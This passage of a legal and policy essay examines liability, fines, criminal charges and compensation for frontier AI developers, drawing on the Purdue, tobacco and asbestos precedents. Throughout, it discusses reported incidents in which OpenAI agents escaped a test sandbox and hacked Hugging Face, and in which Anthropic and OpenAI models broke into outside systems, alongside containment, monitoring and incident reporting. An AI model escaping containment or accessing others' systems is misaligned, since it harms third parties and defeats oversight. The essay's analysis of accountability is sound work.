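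Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits. The Sacklers did not file, but they offered $4.325 billion over ten years if the court would end all claims against them, including claims by people who rejected the deal. A bankruptcy court approved this in 2021. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that bankruptcy law does not allow such a release without the claimants' consent (SCOTUSblog, *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.*). The dissenting justices feared that opioid victims would lose the money the deal had promised them.

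The Sackler family increased its offer. According to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* (2026), written by Purdue's own lawyers, the final plan provides about $7.4 billion. The Sacklers pay up to $6.5 to $7 billion of it, and up to $865 million goes to individual victims. Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* reported that creditors could keep their claims against the family if they accepted a smaller payment. The owners could evidently afford more than they first offered, and the risk of personal lawsuits probably helped persuade them to pay it.

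In April 2026 a court sentenced Purdue to pay a $3.544 billion fine and forfeit $2 billion. KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026) reports that most of this will go unpaid so that the money can go to other creditors, and that the Justice Department expects to collect $225 million. Purdue stopped operating on 1 May, and its business passed to Knoa Pharma, which belongs entirely to a new nonprofit foundation.

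Knoa still makes opioids, including OxyContin, but may not promote them. PharmaVoice reports that it also may not lobby or tie pay to opioid sales. According to Knoa Pharma (2026), an independent monitor supervises the company, and the members of its two boards have no past connection with Purdue, although its interim chief executive was Purdue's chief legal officer. The settlement permanently bars the Sacklers from selling opioids in the United States and requires them and Purdue to publish more than 30 million documents, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026).

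The consultant Michael Abrams complained to PharmaVoice that the Sackler family had taken about $10.7 billion from Purdue and would pay back about $7 billion, and that nobody would go to jail. The family also owed tax on the money, so it kept less than the difference suggests. Even so, the owners were still very rich after the company was destroyed, which is a poor deterrent to the next family in their position.

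Keeping OxyContin on sale is easier to defend. Some patients need it, and much of the danger came from the way Purdue sold it, which Knoa's restrictions address directly. A successor like Knoa could work for an AI developer whose main fault was reckless marketing. It would help much less if the danger came from the model's tendency to escape, because the new owner would inherit that tendency with the weights. Nonprofit control is not enough by itself either. A foundation controls OpenAI, but OpenAI, unlike Knoa, has investors who expect a return.

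### Why a developer cannot blame its model

Announcing California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Existing law supports him. A negligence case is about what the company did, and OpenAI chose the hacking tasks, reduced the model's safeguards and built the sandbox. The model has no money to pay damages. It is also property, and when property does harm, courts generally look for a person to hold responsible, as they do when a dog bites a neighbour. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that the law treats AI as an object wherever it has addressed the question.

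After its website's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about fares, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

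A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did, but that argument depends on what the developer itself knew. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the July attack that its agents had escaped. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own account that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If the allegation is true, the agents' unpredictability makes OpenAI's position worse, because a company that knows its agents are unpredictable has more reason to watch them.

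### Legal personhood for AI

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies are legal persons, and some scholars think that certain AI systems should be too. A practical version of this proposal does not depend on whether AI is conscious. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately, so an AI system could be subject to sanctions without having a right to vote.

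Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem by letting courts arrest a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

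Comparing AI agents to ships is useful, but it does not require legal personhood. Alexander and colleagues explain that a court that arrests a ship is using its power over property to deal with owners it cannot reach, without treating the ship as a person. It could do the same with an agent's servers and bank account. But they think that treating every future AI system as an object will strain the law, for instance if people want to marry companion robots or leave them money.

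The main fear is that legal personhood for AI agents would let companies escape liability. A developer could make each of its riskiest agents a separate legal person, give it $10,000 and tell victims to sue the agent. Companies already use subsidiaries in a similar way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York cab owner divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. One of the cabs seriously injured a pedestrian, and the state's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make the owner personally liable.

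Lawmakers could avoid this problem by keeping the developer fully liable and making the agent an additional party to sue. They could also require any agent with legal personhood to carry enough insurance. Leibo and colleagues also want to cover agents whose owners exist but are unknown, and these are the difficult cases. If only the agent were liable, owners would have a reason to hide, so a register of owners would have to come first. The July attack did not raise this difficulty because the agents' ownership was known.

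### When software is a product

Victims also benefit if courts treat AI services as products, since a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product. The claimant still has to prove the defect, and American courts often judge a design by whether a safer one was feasible, which brings the claim close to negligence.

Courts have traditionally applied product liability rules to physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it accepted that an aeronautical chart can be a product, because pilots use it as a tool, and suggested that software might be one too. A chatbot resembles a book because its output is words, but it also resembles a tool because engineers designed how it produces them.

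The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component, so a company that supplies a model may be liable for a service that someone else builds on it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury or appeals court had considered these points.

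Others are now making similar arguments against OpenAI. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) brings strict liability claims over ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings, and repeats both as negligence claims. The case could therefore survive a ruling that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

The European Union has settled the question through its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive defines software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but excludes free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer remains responsible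 for defects that arise later through updates it controls. It can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but not if its own tests had found the problem. Member states may remove this defence.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it, mainly for death, injury and damage to private property or data. Like American product law, it probably does not cover a model in training, so it leaves most of the risk from scaling to negligence law and regulation.

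### Rules for companies and rules for models

Regulators must decide whether to attach their rules to models or to the companies that build them. Many existing rules apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explains the appeal of this approach: computing power is closely related to capability for a given type of model, it is fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

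Caputo (2025) warns that this approach relies on the scale of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, as a rough predictor of what the model will be able to do. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning and giving models more time to reason, so a threshold based on pretraining can miss dangerous models. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold as hardware and algorithms improve, whereas California's law requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

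*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A legislature could regulate every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. The clear advantage is that such rules can address risks that arise before release. OpenAI was testing unreleased models when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so rules that applied only after release would have come too late. A company's containment, monitoring and weight security also affect all its models, including those it never sells. A proposal in Lawfare would similarly have an industry body write rules that bind every frontier developer and carry the force of law, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then a federal court.

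Rules that apply only to large companies would miss a small one that downloads powerful weights and trains them further to design pathogens. A developer might also move its riskiest training to an affiliate, so the law would have to treat related companies as one. Purdue had an affiliate plead guilty, which shows that the consequences can depend heavily on which company the law holds responsible.

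Regulation can combine rules for companies with rules for models. California's 2025 law uses a computing threshold to identify frontier developers, then applies its heaviest duties only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Rules for companies seem better for training and internal use, but rules for releasing weights need to depend on what the model can do, whoever built it.

### When directors and officers are personally liable

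Executives are liable for wrongs in which they personally take part, but not for everything their company does. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), California's supreme court held that a woman could personally sue the directors of her building's association. She had put up outdoor lights after a burglar broke into her flat, and the directors ordered her to disconnect them. An intruder attacked her that night.

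Some claimants say that Altman personally took part in the wrongdoing they allege. In an amended complaint for Allan Brooks, a user who developed delusions, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) alleges that Altman and OpenAI intentionally cut short safety testing to rush ChatGPT to market. If Brooks proves that Altman made that decision, being chief executive will not protect him. Proving only that Altman was in charge while other people made it would not be enough.

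In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that the state named no executive and blamed the company's "internal culture". California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Without internal documents, it is easier to blame a company's culture than a particular person's decision.

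Directors also owe a duty to their own company to monitor its most serious risks. The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a decision of a court in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up a system that brings such risks to their attention, or if they consciously ignore the system's warnings. Bad judgement or ordinary carelessness does not breach the duty.

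Shareholders rarely win lawsuits accusing directors of failing to oversee a company's risks, but courts have been more receptive when the risk is central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021 a court allowed a similar case over Boeing's 737 MAX, which had crashed twice, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, the same court held that officers also have a duty of oversight, generally within their own area of responsibility.

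Containment is as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A board that received no regular reports on it would struggle to defend itself against a shareholder suit. OpenAI's board has a safety committee, so a shareholder would more likely have to prove that directors saw a warning and deliberately did nothing. The company's two pauses in training would help the directors rebut that claim.

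*Caremark* has two limits. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company and not to the people it harmed. Delaware courts have also mostly applied the duty to breaches of the law, and have been reluctant to punish directors for business risks that turned out badly. Directors who knowingly approve a dangerous but lawful training run are therefore probably safe from liability under *Caremark*. If a statute required proof of containment before each run, directors who knowingly ignored it would be much more exposed.

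### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The directors can therefore slow a training run at the shareholders' expense, and cannot plausibly say that a duty to maximise profit obliges them to keep scaling.

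The status allows directors to be cautious but doesn't require much caution. Directors generally satisfy the duty if they have no conflict of interest and make an informed decision that a reasonable person could defend, and the race argument may well be enough for that. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Neither Hugging Face nor the family of someone who died could have used this route.

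When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security matters. This rule is stricter and more useful than public benefit status because it specifies which interest comes first and gives public officials a basis for holding directors to it.

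## Fines, civil penalties and criminal charges

A fine can mark conduct as wrong even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Most people who want to fine AI developers hope it will also make other companies more careful. Whether it does depends on the size of the fine, how much the company gained from the conduct, and how likely the authorities were to catch it.

### How large a fine must be

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than it expects to pay. If G is the gain, p the chance of being caught and fined, and F the fine, the company expects to pay p × F, so the fine deters it only if F is greater than G ÷ p.

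Suppose a developer would save $40 million by starting a training run before its engineers have repaired the sandbox. If regulators catch one such breach in four, the fine has to exceed $160 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. A $40 million fine would cancel the gain from a breach that was caught, but a company that broke the rule repeatedly would still gain an average of $30 million per breach. If regulators caught half the breaches, a fine just over $80 million would be enough. Inspectors and reporting duties can therefore reduce the fine needed by helping regulators catch more breaches.

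Any compensation the company expects to pay also counts towards the total, so the fine only has to make up the difference. A fine is weaker because shareholders pay it, possibly years later, when the manager who took the risk may already have collected a bonus and left. Its effect is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

A fine based on the company's gain suits conduct that the law wants to stop completely, such as skipping a cheap repair. For useful activities that sometimes cause harm, economists usually prefer to base the fine on the harm, so that a company continues only when the benefits outweigh it. People who disagree about whether anyone should train stronger models will therefore disagree about which fine is right.

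### What the tobacco companies knew

Tobacco is the usual precedent for suing an industry over a danger it knew about. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York and agreed on a joint publicity campaign. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they did not believe their products were harmful and promised to cooperate with public health experts.

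In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the research and found that it tended to confirm the link between smoking and cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

AI developers have been much more open about the dangers of their technology. The closest parallel is California's allegation that OpenAI gave false assurances about its safeguards.

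### The 1998 settlement

Smokers who sued tobacco companies had almost always lost, largely because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. Mississippi avoided this problem in 1994 by suing to recover the public money it had spent treating smokers. Other states followed, and leaked documents and court orders exposed the companies' internal research.

Four states settled separately for about $40 billion over 25 years. In November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest tobacco companies, which agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. The companies also agreed to stop using billboards, cartoon characters and most branded merchandise, to close the industry bodies that had spread doubt about the science, and to pay for a foundation to discourage young people from smoking. In return, the states dropped their claims.

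The payments rise and fall with the companies' cigarette sales, so they work more like a tax on future sales than a penalty for past deception. The companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack that month, so smokers covered much of the expense. The arrangement also gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales, and several borrowed against the future payments.

### *United States v. Philip Morris*

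The US federal government sued the major tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a 1970 law that was aimed mainly at organised crime but also allows civil cases. It asked for $280 billion, its estimate of what the companies had earned from people who became addicted when young.

In 2005 an appeals court ruled, by two votes to one, that the government could not collect the money. The law lets judges "prevent and restrain" violations, and the majority held that this covers only future violations. Taking past profits would discourage other companies, but the majority reasoned that any painful remedy would do the same.

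The trial judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in August 2006 that the companies had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes and marketing to young people. She wrote that they had sold their product "with zeal, with deception". The earlier ruling prevented her from making them give up their profits, but she banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections and internal documents. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017.

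The government proved one of the longest corporate frauds on record but recovered none of the profits. Legislators who want to take an AI developer's profits should therefore explicitly authorize this in the law.

Cigarettes stayed on sale throughout. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco in 2009, it barred the agency from banning all cigarettes or requiring their nicotine to be cut to zero.

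### Whether the tobacco cases reduced smoking

About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 24% in 1998, 21% in 2006 and under 12% in 2022. Most of the decline came before the 1998 tobacco settlement or long after it, and adult smoking did not fall noticeably faster in the years just after the settlement. Smoking among high school students did fall faster, from about 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003.

Higher prices explain part of this. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%. The companies raised the price of a pack by roughly a fifth in November 1998, which suggests a fall of about 8%. But states also raised cigarette taxes, the federal tax went up by 62 cents in 2009, and many cities and states banned smoking indoors. These effects overlapped, so they are hard to separate.

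The evidence is better for the foundation's advertising campaign, because young people in some areas saw far more of it than those in others. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002. The states spent only a small share of their settlement money on preventing smoking.

The companies mostly obeyed the specific bans, but the Federal Trade Commission found that their spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003. Most of the later spending went on discounts, which offset part of the price rise. Kessler found that the deception had continued after the settlement. When a federal law banned the word "light" on packs, companies sold similar cigarettes in packs of different colours.

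The settlement reduced smoking mainly by raising cigarette prices and paying for prevention. There is little sign that it made the companies more honest. A fixed fine on an AI developer would not raise prices in the same way. The nearest equivalent would be a charge on the computing power used for training, which none of the main AI laws imposes.

### Penalties in the new AI laws

Under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026).

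New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, and limited the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

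The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if the company withholds information or refuses to let the Commission test a model.

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum fine | As a share of $50 billion in annual sales |
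|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Missing documents or incident reports, false statements, breaking the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | Intentional or negligent breaches, including poor risk management, and obstructing the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover | 3%, or $1.5 billion |

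OpenAI's sales are running at about $50 billion a year, so it takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Even if each of the 80 or more losses of control that California describes counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty, at $1 million per violation, would equal little more than 14 hours of sales. Most of them probably would not count, because SB 53 generally requires a report of a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured.

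The European maximum is more serious, but it might still be too low. If the Commission punished one breach in four, a $1.5 billion fine would deter a company only from breaches worth less than $375 million, or under three days of OpenAI's sales. Releasing a leading model a month earlier could be worth more. The maximum also depends on sales in the previous financial year, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's current sales. But the Commission can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and losing European customers could cost more than the fine.

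Neither state law makes it an offence to cause a catastrophe. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer must explain how it manages such risks, but the penalty section may not apply if it publishes a weak plan and follows it.

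Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that laws of this kind let the company being judged decide which risks are tolerable. They can also penalise developers for making stricter commitments. A developer that promises to stop any escaped agent within a minute but takes five has broken its framework, while a rival that promised only to "respond appropriately" has not. Singhal accepts that the frameworks can still reduce risk. Even a weak plan is public, so customers and legislators can criticise it. A law that set a minimum standard for containment would address both problems.

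Older laws may expose developers to larger penalties. In its case over the July attack, the California Attorney General relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can find many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its safeguards and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, more than the EU could impose. The state would have to prove that the assurances were misleading, which it would not need to do to punish a missed report under SB 53.

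### The chance of being caught

Regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when it gained its powers in August. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the AI Act after a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers.

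If an AI system escapes but harms nobody outside the company, the only evidence may be in the company's own logs. This makes reporting duties more valuable than their fines alone would make them, since they also raise the chance of detecting violations of every other law. But a company will report honestly only if the penalty for hiding an incident is much larger than the penalty for having one. SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum for failing to report an incident and for violating the developer's own safety framework. A developer whose incident also violated its framework might therefore save money by staying silent if it had a good chance of going undetected.

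### The EU's research exemption

The AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, according to the text in AGORA. The July attack began in a test, and an Anthropic model also broke into three outside organisations during tests. The Commission therefore has to show that the Act covers these incidents.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the EU AI Act clearly does not cover an escaped agent. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put such an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

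It is sensible to treat an escape differently from an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but the text of the Act gives the Commission only limited support for doing so. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system outside the laboratory for its intended purpose. The July attack does not seem to fit that definition, because nobody intended the agents to test themselves on Hugging Face.

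The Commission would have a stronger argument about models that OpenAI sells. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, and the Commission told Soares that this duty lasts from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. If OpenAI later sold a model that had escaped during testing, the Commission could argue that the company had failed in its duty before release. This argument would not apply to a model that the company never released, unless using the model internally also brings it under the Act.

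Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act generally applies to a company's internal use of its models, although arguably not to testing before that use. A separate exemption covers models developed and used only for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes science under controlled conditions from work on new products. On that reading, a developer could not avoid the Act by calling the training of its next commercial model science. Pistillo concedes that the boundary is unclear, partly because some real science, such as the work at the CERN particle accelerator, is done on a very large scale.

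OpenAI could also argue that it cannot be fined for conduct before 2 August 2026. The relevant duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until that date, which was after the attack on Hugging Face. A court might accept this argument. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued after that date, or that a company gave incomplete answers to its questions.

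The European Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic since the autumn. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that both companies had volunteered documents, and that the EU's AI Office found the documents insufficient and then sent formal requests. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

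### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The news came a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary AI accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays Axios's account, which came from a person familiar with the investigation. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. It could compare the incident records with the marketing to find out whether the companies' public assurances matched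 what they knew.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company the first time it deceives or unfairly harms consumers. The agency usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ruled that the agency could not recover consumers' money through the type of lawsuit it had mainly used to do so.

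A second violation can be expensive. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken that order. The settlement was about 9% of its previous year's revenue, three times the share the AI Act allows. An FTC order on containment could give a developer a strong reason to be careful, but only after the agency had investigated it, obtained the order and caught it breaking the terms.

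### Criminal charges under existing law

Under a rule the Supreme Court approved in 1909, an American company is generally criminally responsible for a federal crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors would have a simple case if OpenAI had told 700 employees to break into Hugging Face.

The agents are not employees, and the main federal law against hacking applies only when someone intentionally accesses a computer without permission. It punishes reckless damage too, but only if the break-in was intentional. A manager who carelessly deployed agents, without wanting or expecting them to attack anyone, probably did not commit this crime. The manager's legal position would be much worse if they saw the agents inside Hugging Face and let them continue to see what would happen.

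*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a gap in criminal liability that arises because software has no guilty mind, and its developer and user may not have intended what it did. Krook's example is the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. A person who said this would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. The judge who sentenced Chail did not consider whether the chatbot's maker was responsible.

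Prosecutors have more options if someone dies, because recklessness or gross negligence can be enough to convict a company of manslaughter. In 2020 the Californian power company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its badly maintained equipment started the state's deadliest wildfire. The fine was about $3.5 million, roughly the legal maximum, although PG&E paid victims billions of dollars separately.

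Federal fines can be larger, up to twice what a company gained from a crime or twice what others lost. By Becker's formula, a fine of twice the gain deters only if the chance of conviction is more than one in two. Few corporate crimes carry that high a chance of conviction, but a convicted company can also lose government contracts, and its managers may conclude that they could be charged next.

Authorities in Florida and France have opened criminal inquiries into AI companies over products that the public uses. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general announced one into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in the shooting at Florida State University. In February 2026 French police searched the Paris offices of Musk's social network X, in an investigation that includes sexual deepfakes made with its chatbot, Grok.

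After the July attack, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, which Axios took as a sign that they might use computer-crime and other laws. According to Bot Mutiny, a legal nonprofit has also brought a civil suit under California's computer-crime statute, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. No prosecutor is publicly known to have charged a frontier developer over an escape.

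### Proposals for new offences

Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems harm the public or create systemic risks. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the agent to commit a crime. Food and drug law already has similar offences, and Purdue's executives pleaded guilty to one of them. Krook also considers making AI agents themselves criminally responsible but rejects this as impractical.

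The main objection to strict criminal liability is that a conviction is supposed to mean that someone did wrong. A developer that took every reasonable precaution may owe compensation, but it does not deserve a conviction. Strict liability also weakens the incentive to be careful if careful and careless companies face the same charge.

Britain's Bribery Act 2010 offers a better model. Under the Act, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence could apply to an AI developer whose agents break into other people's computers, unless the developer proves that its containment and monitoring were adequate. Prosecutors would not need to find an employee who intended the attack or piece together what different employees knew. The developer would have to explain its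 precautions, since it has the best evidence about them.

Under this offence, courts would still have to decide what counts as adequate while the technology is changing quickly. The offence could also make employees reluctant to report an escape, because their report might start a prosecution. Legislators could address this by setting a lighter penalty for companies that report promptly and making concealment a separate, more serious offence.

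The proposal would punish only escapes that have already happened. Legislators could also make it a crime to begin a dangerous training run without the required safeguards, as reckless driving is a crime even if nobody is hurt. The proposed ban on superintelligence goes further and would impose criminal penalties for building the systems it forbids. An offence of unsafe training is easier to justify if the law specifies the required safeguards in advance. Otherwise researchers could face prison because a jury disagreed with them about a risk that experts still dispute.

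### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The state laws may not last. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development.

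An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress has to pass a statute that overrides the state law, or a court has to find that the law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. Congress has not passed such a statute, so SB 53 remains in force. Lawyers widely expect challenges to the RAISE Act, but it will take effect unless a court blocks it, according to PYMNTS.

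A state can often regulate what companies sell within its borders even if that changes how they work elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers keep pigs, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states. The ruling weakens an argument the government could make, that two states are in effect regulating a national industry. AI developers would probably need a better argument than the cost of complying with several sets of rules.

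If Congress replaced the state laws with a stronger federal one, companies would face a single standard and regulators could impose fines large enough to matter. If it abolished the state laws without replacing them, the lost fines would be small, but developers would no longer have to report incidents. A broader override that also blocked state consumer protection claims against AI companies would remove much larger penalties, including those California is seeking from OpenAI.

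## Compensation when the harm could exceed what a firm can pay

A company can pay fines and damages only up to what it and its insurers have. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed even what the insurance industry could cover. Most victims of such an incident would receive no compensation. The limit also gives the company less reason to prevent the incident.

### What a firm stands to lose

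Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. If the disaster would cost $50 billion, the developer expects to pay $500 million a year, so a precaution that halved the chance would be worth $250 million a year to it. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the same precaution would save the public an expected $5 billion a year but would still be worth only $250 million to the developer, which cannot lose more than it owns. A precaution that shrank the disaster from $1 trillion to $100 billion would be worth nothing to the developer, because it would lose everything in either case.

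Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when the harm it causes could exceed what it can pay. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm gets.

Cristian Trout, who works for a firm that insures AI risks, estimated in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of liability cover. Trout thought Google and Microsoft could easily pay a judgment of that size, but that it might bankrupt several start-ups. In mid-2025 it was unclear whether Anthropic could pay, although it has since raised four times that amount in its share sale. Ordinary policies would help little in a catastrophe, because they almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

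Trout also came to doubt that inability to pay is the main reason developers take too little care. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, and puts more weight on the race for customers and on founders' overconfidence. This is a guess about two people, but a plausible one. Even if Trout is right about why developers take too little care, victims would still need someone to pay them.

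### Johns-Manville

Johns-Manville was once the largest American producer of asbestos, a cheap, fire-resistant mineral. Asbestos fibres scar the lungs and cause cancers such as mesothelioma, often decades after someone inhales them. Two federal judges, Weinstein and Lifland, wrote in *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig* (2002) that Americans knew of the main dangers as early as the 1930s.

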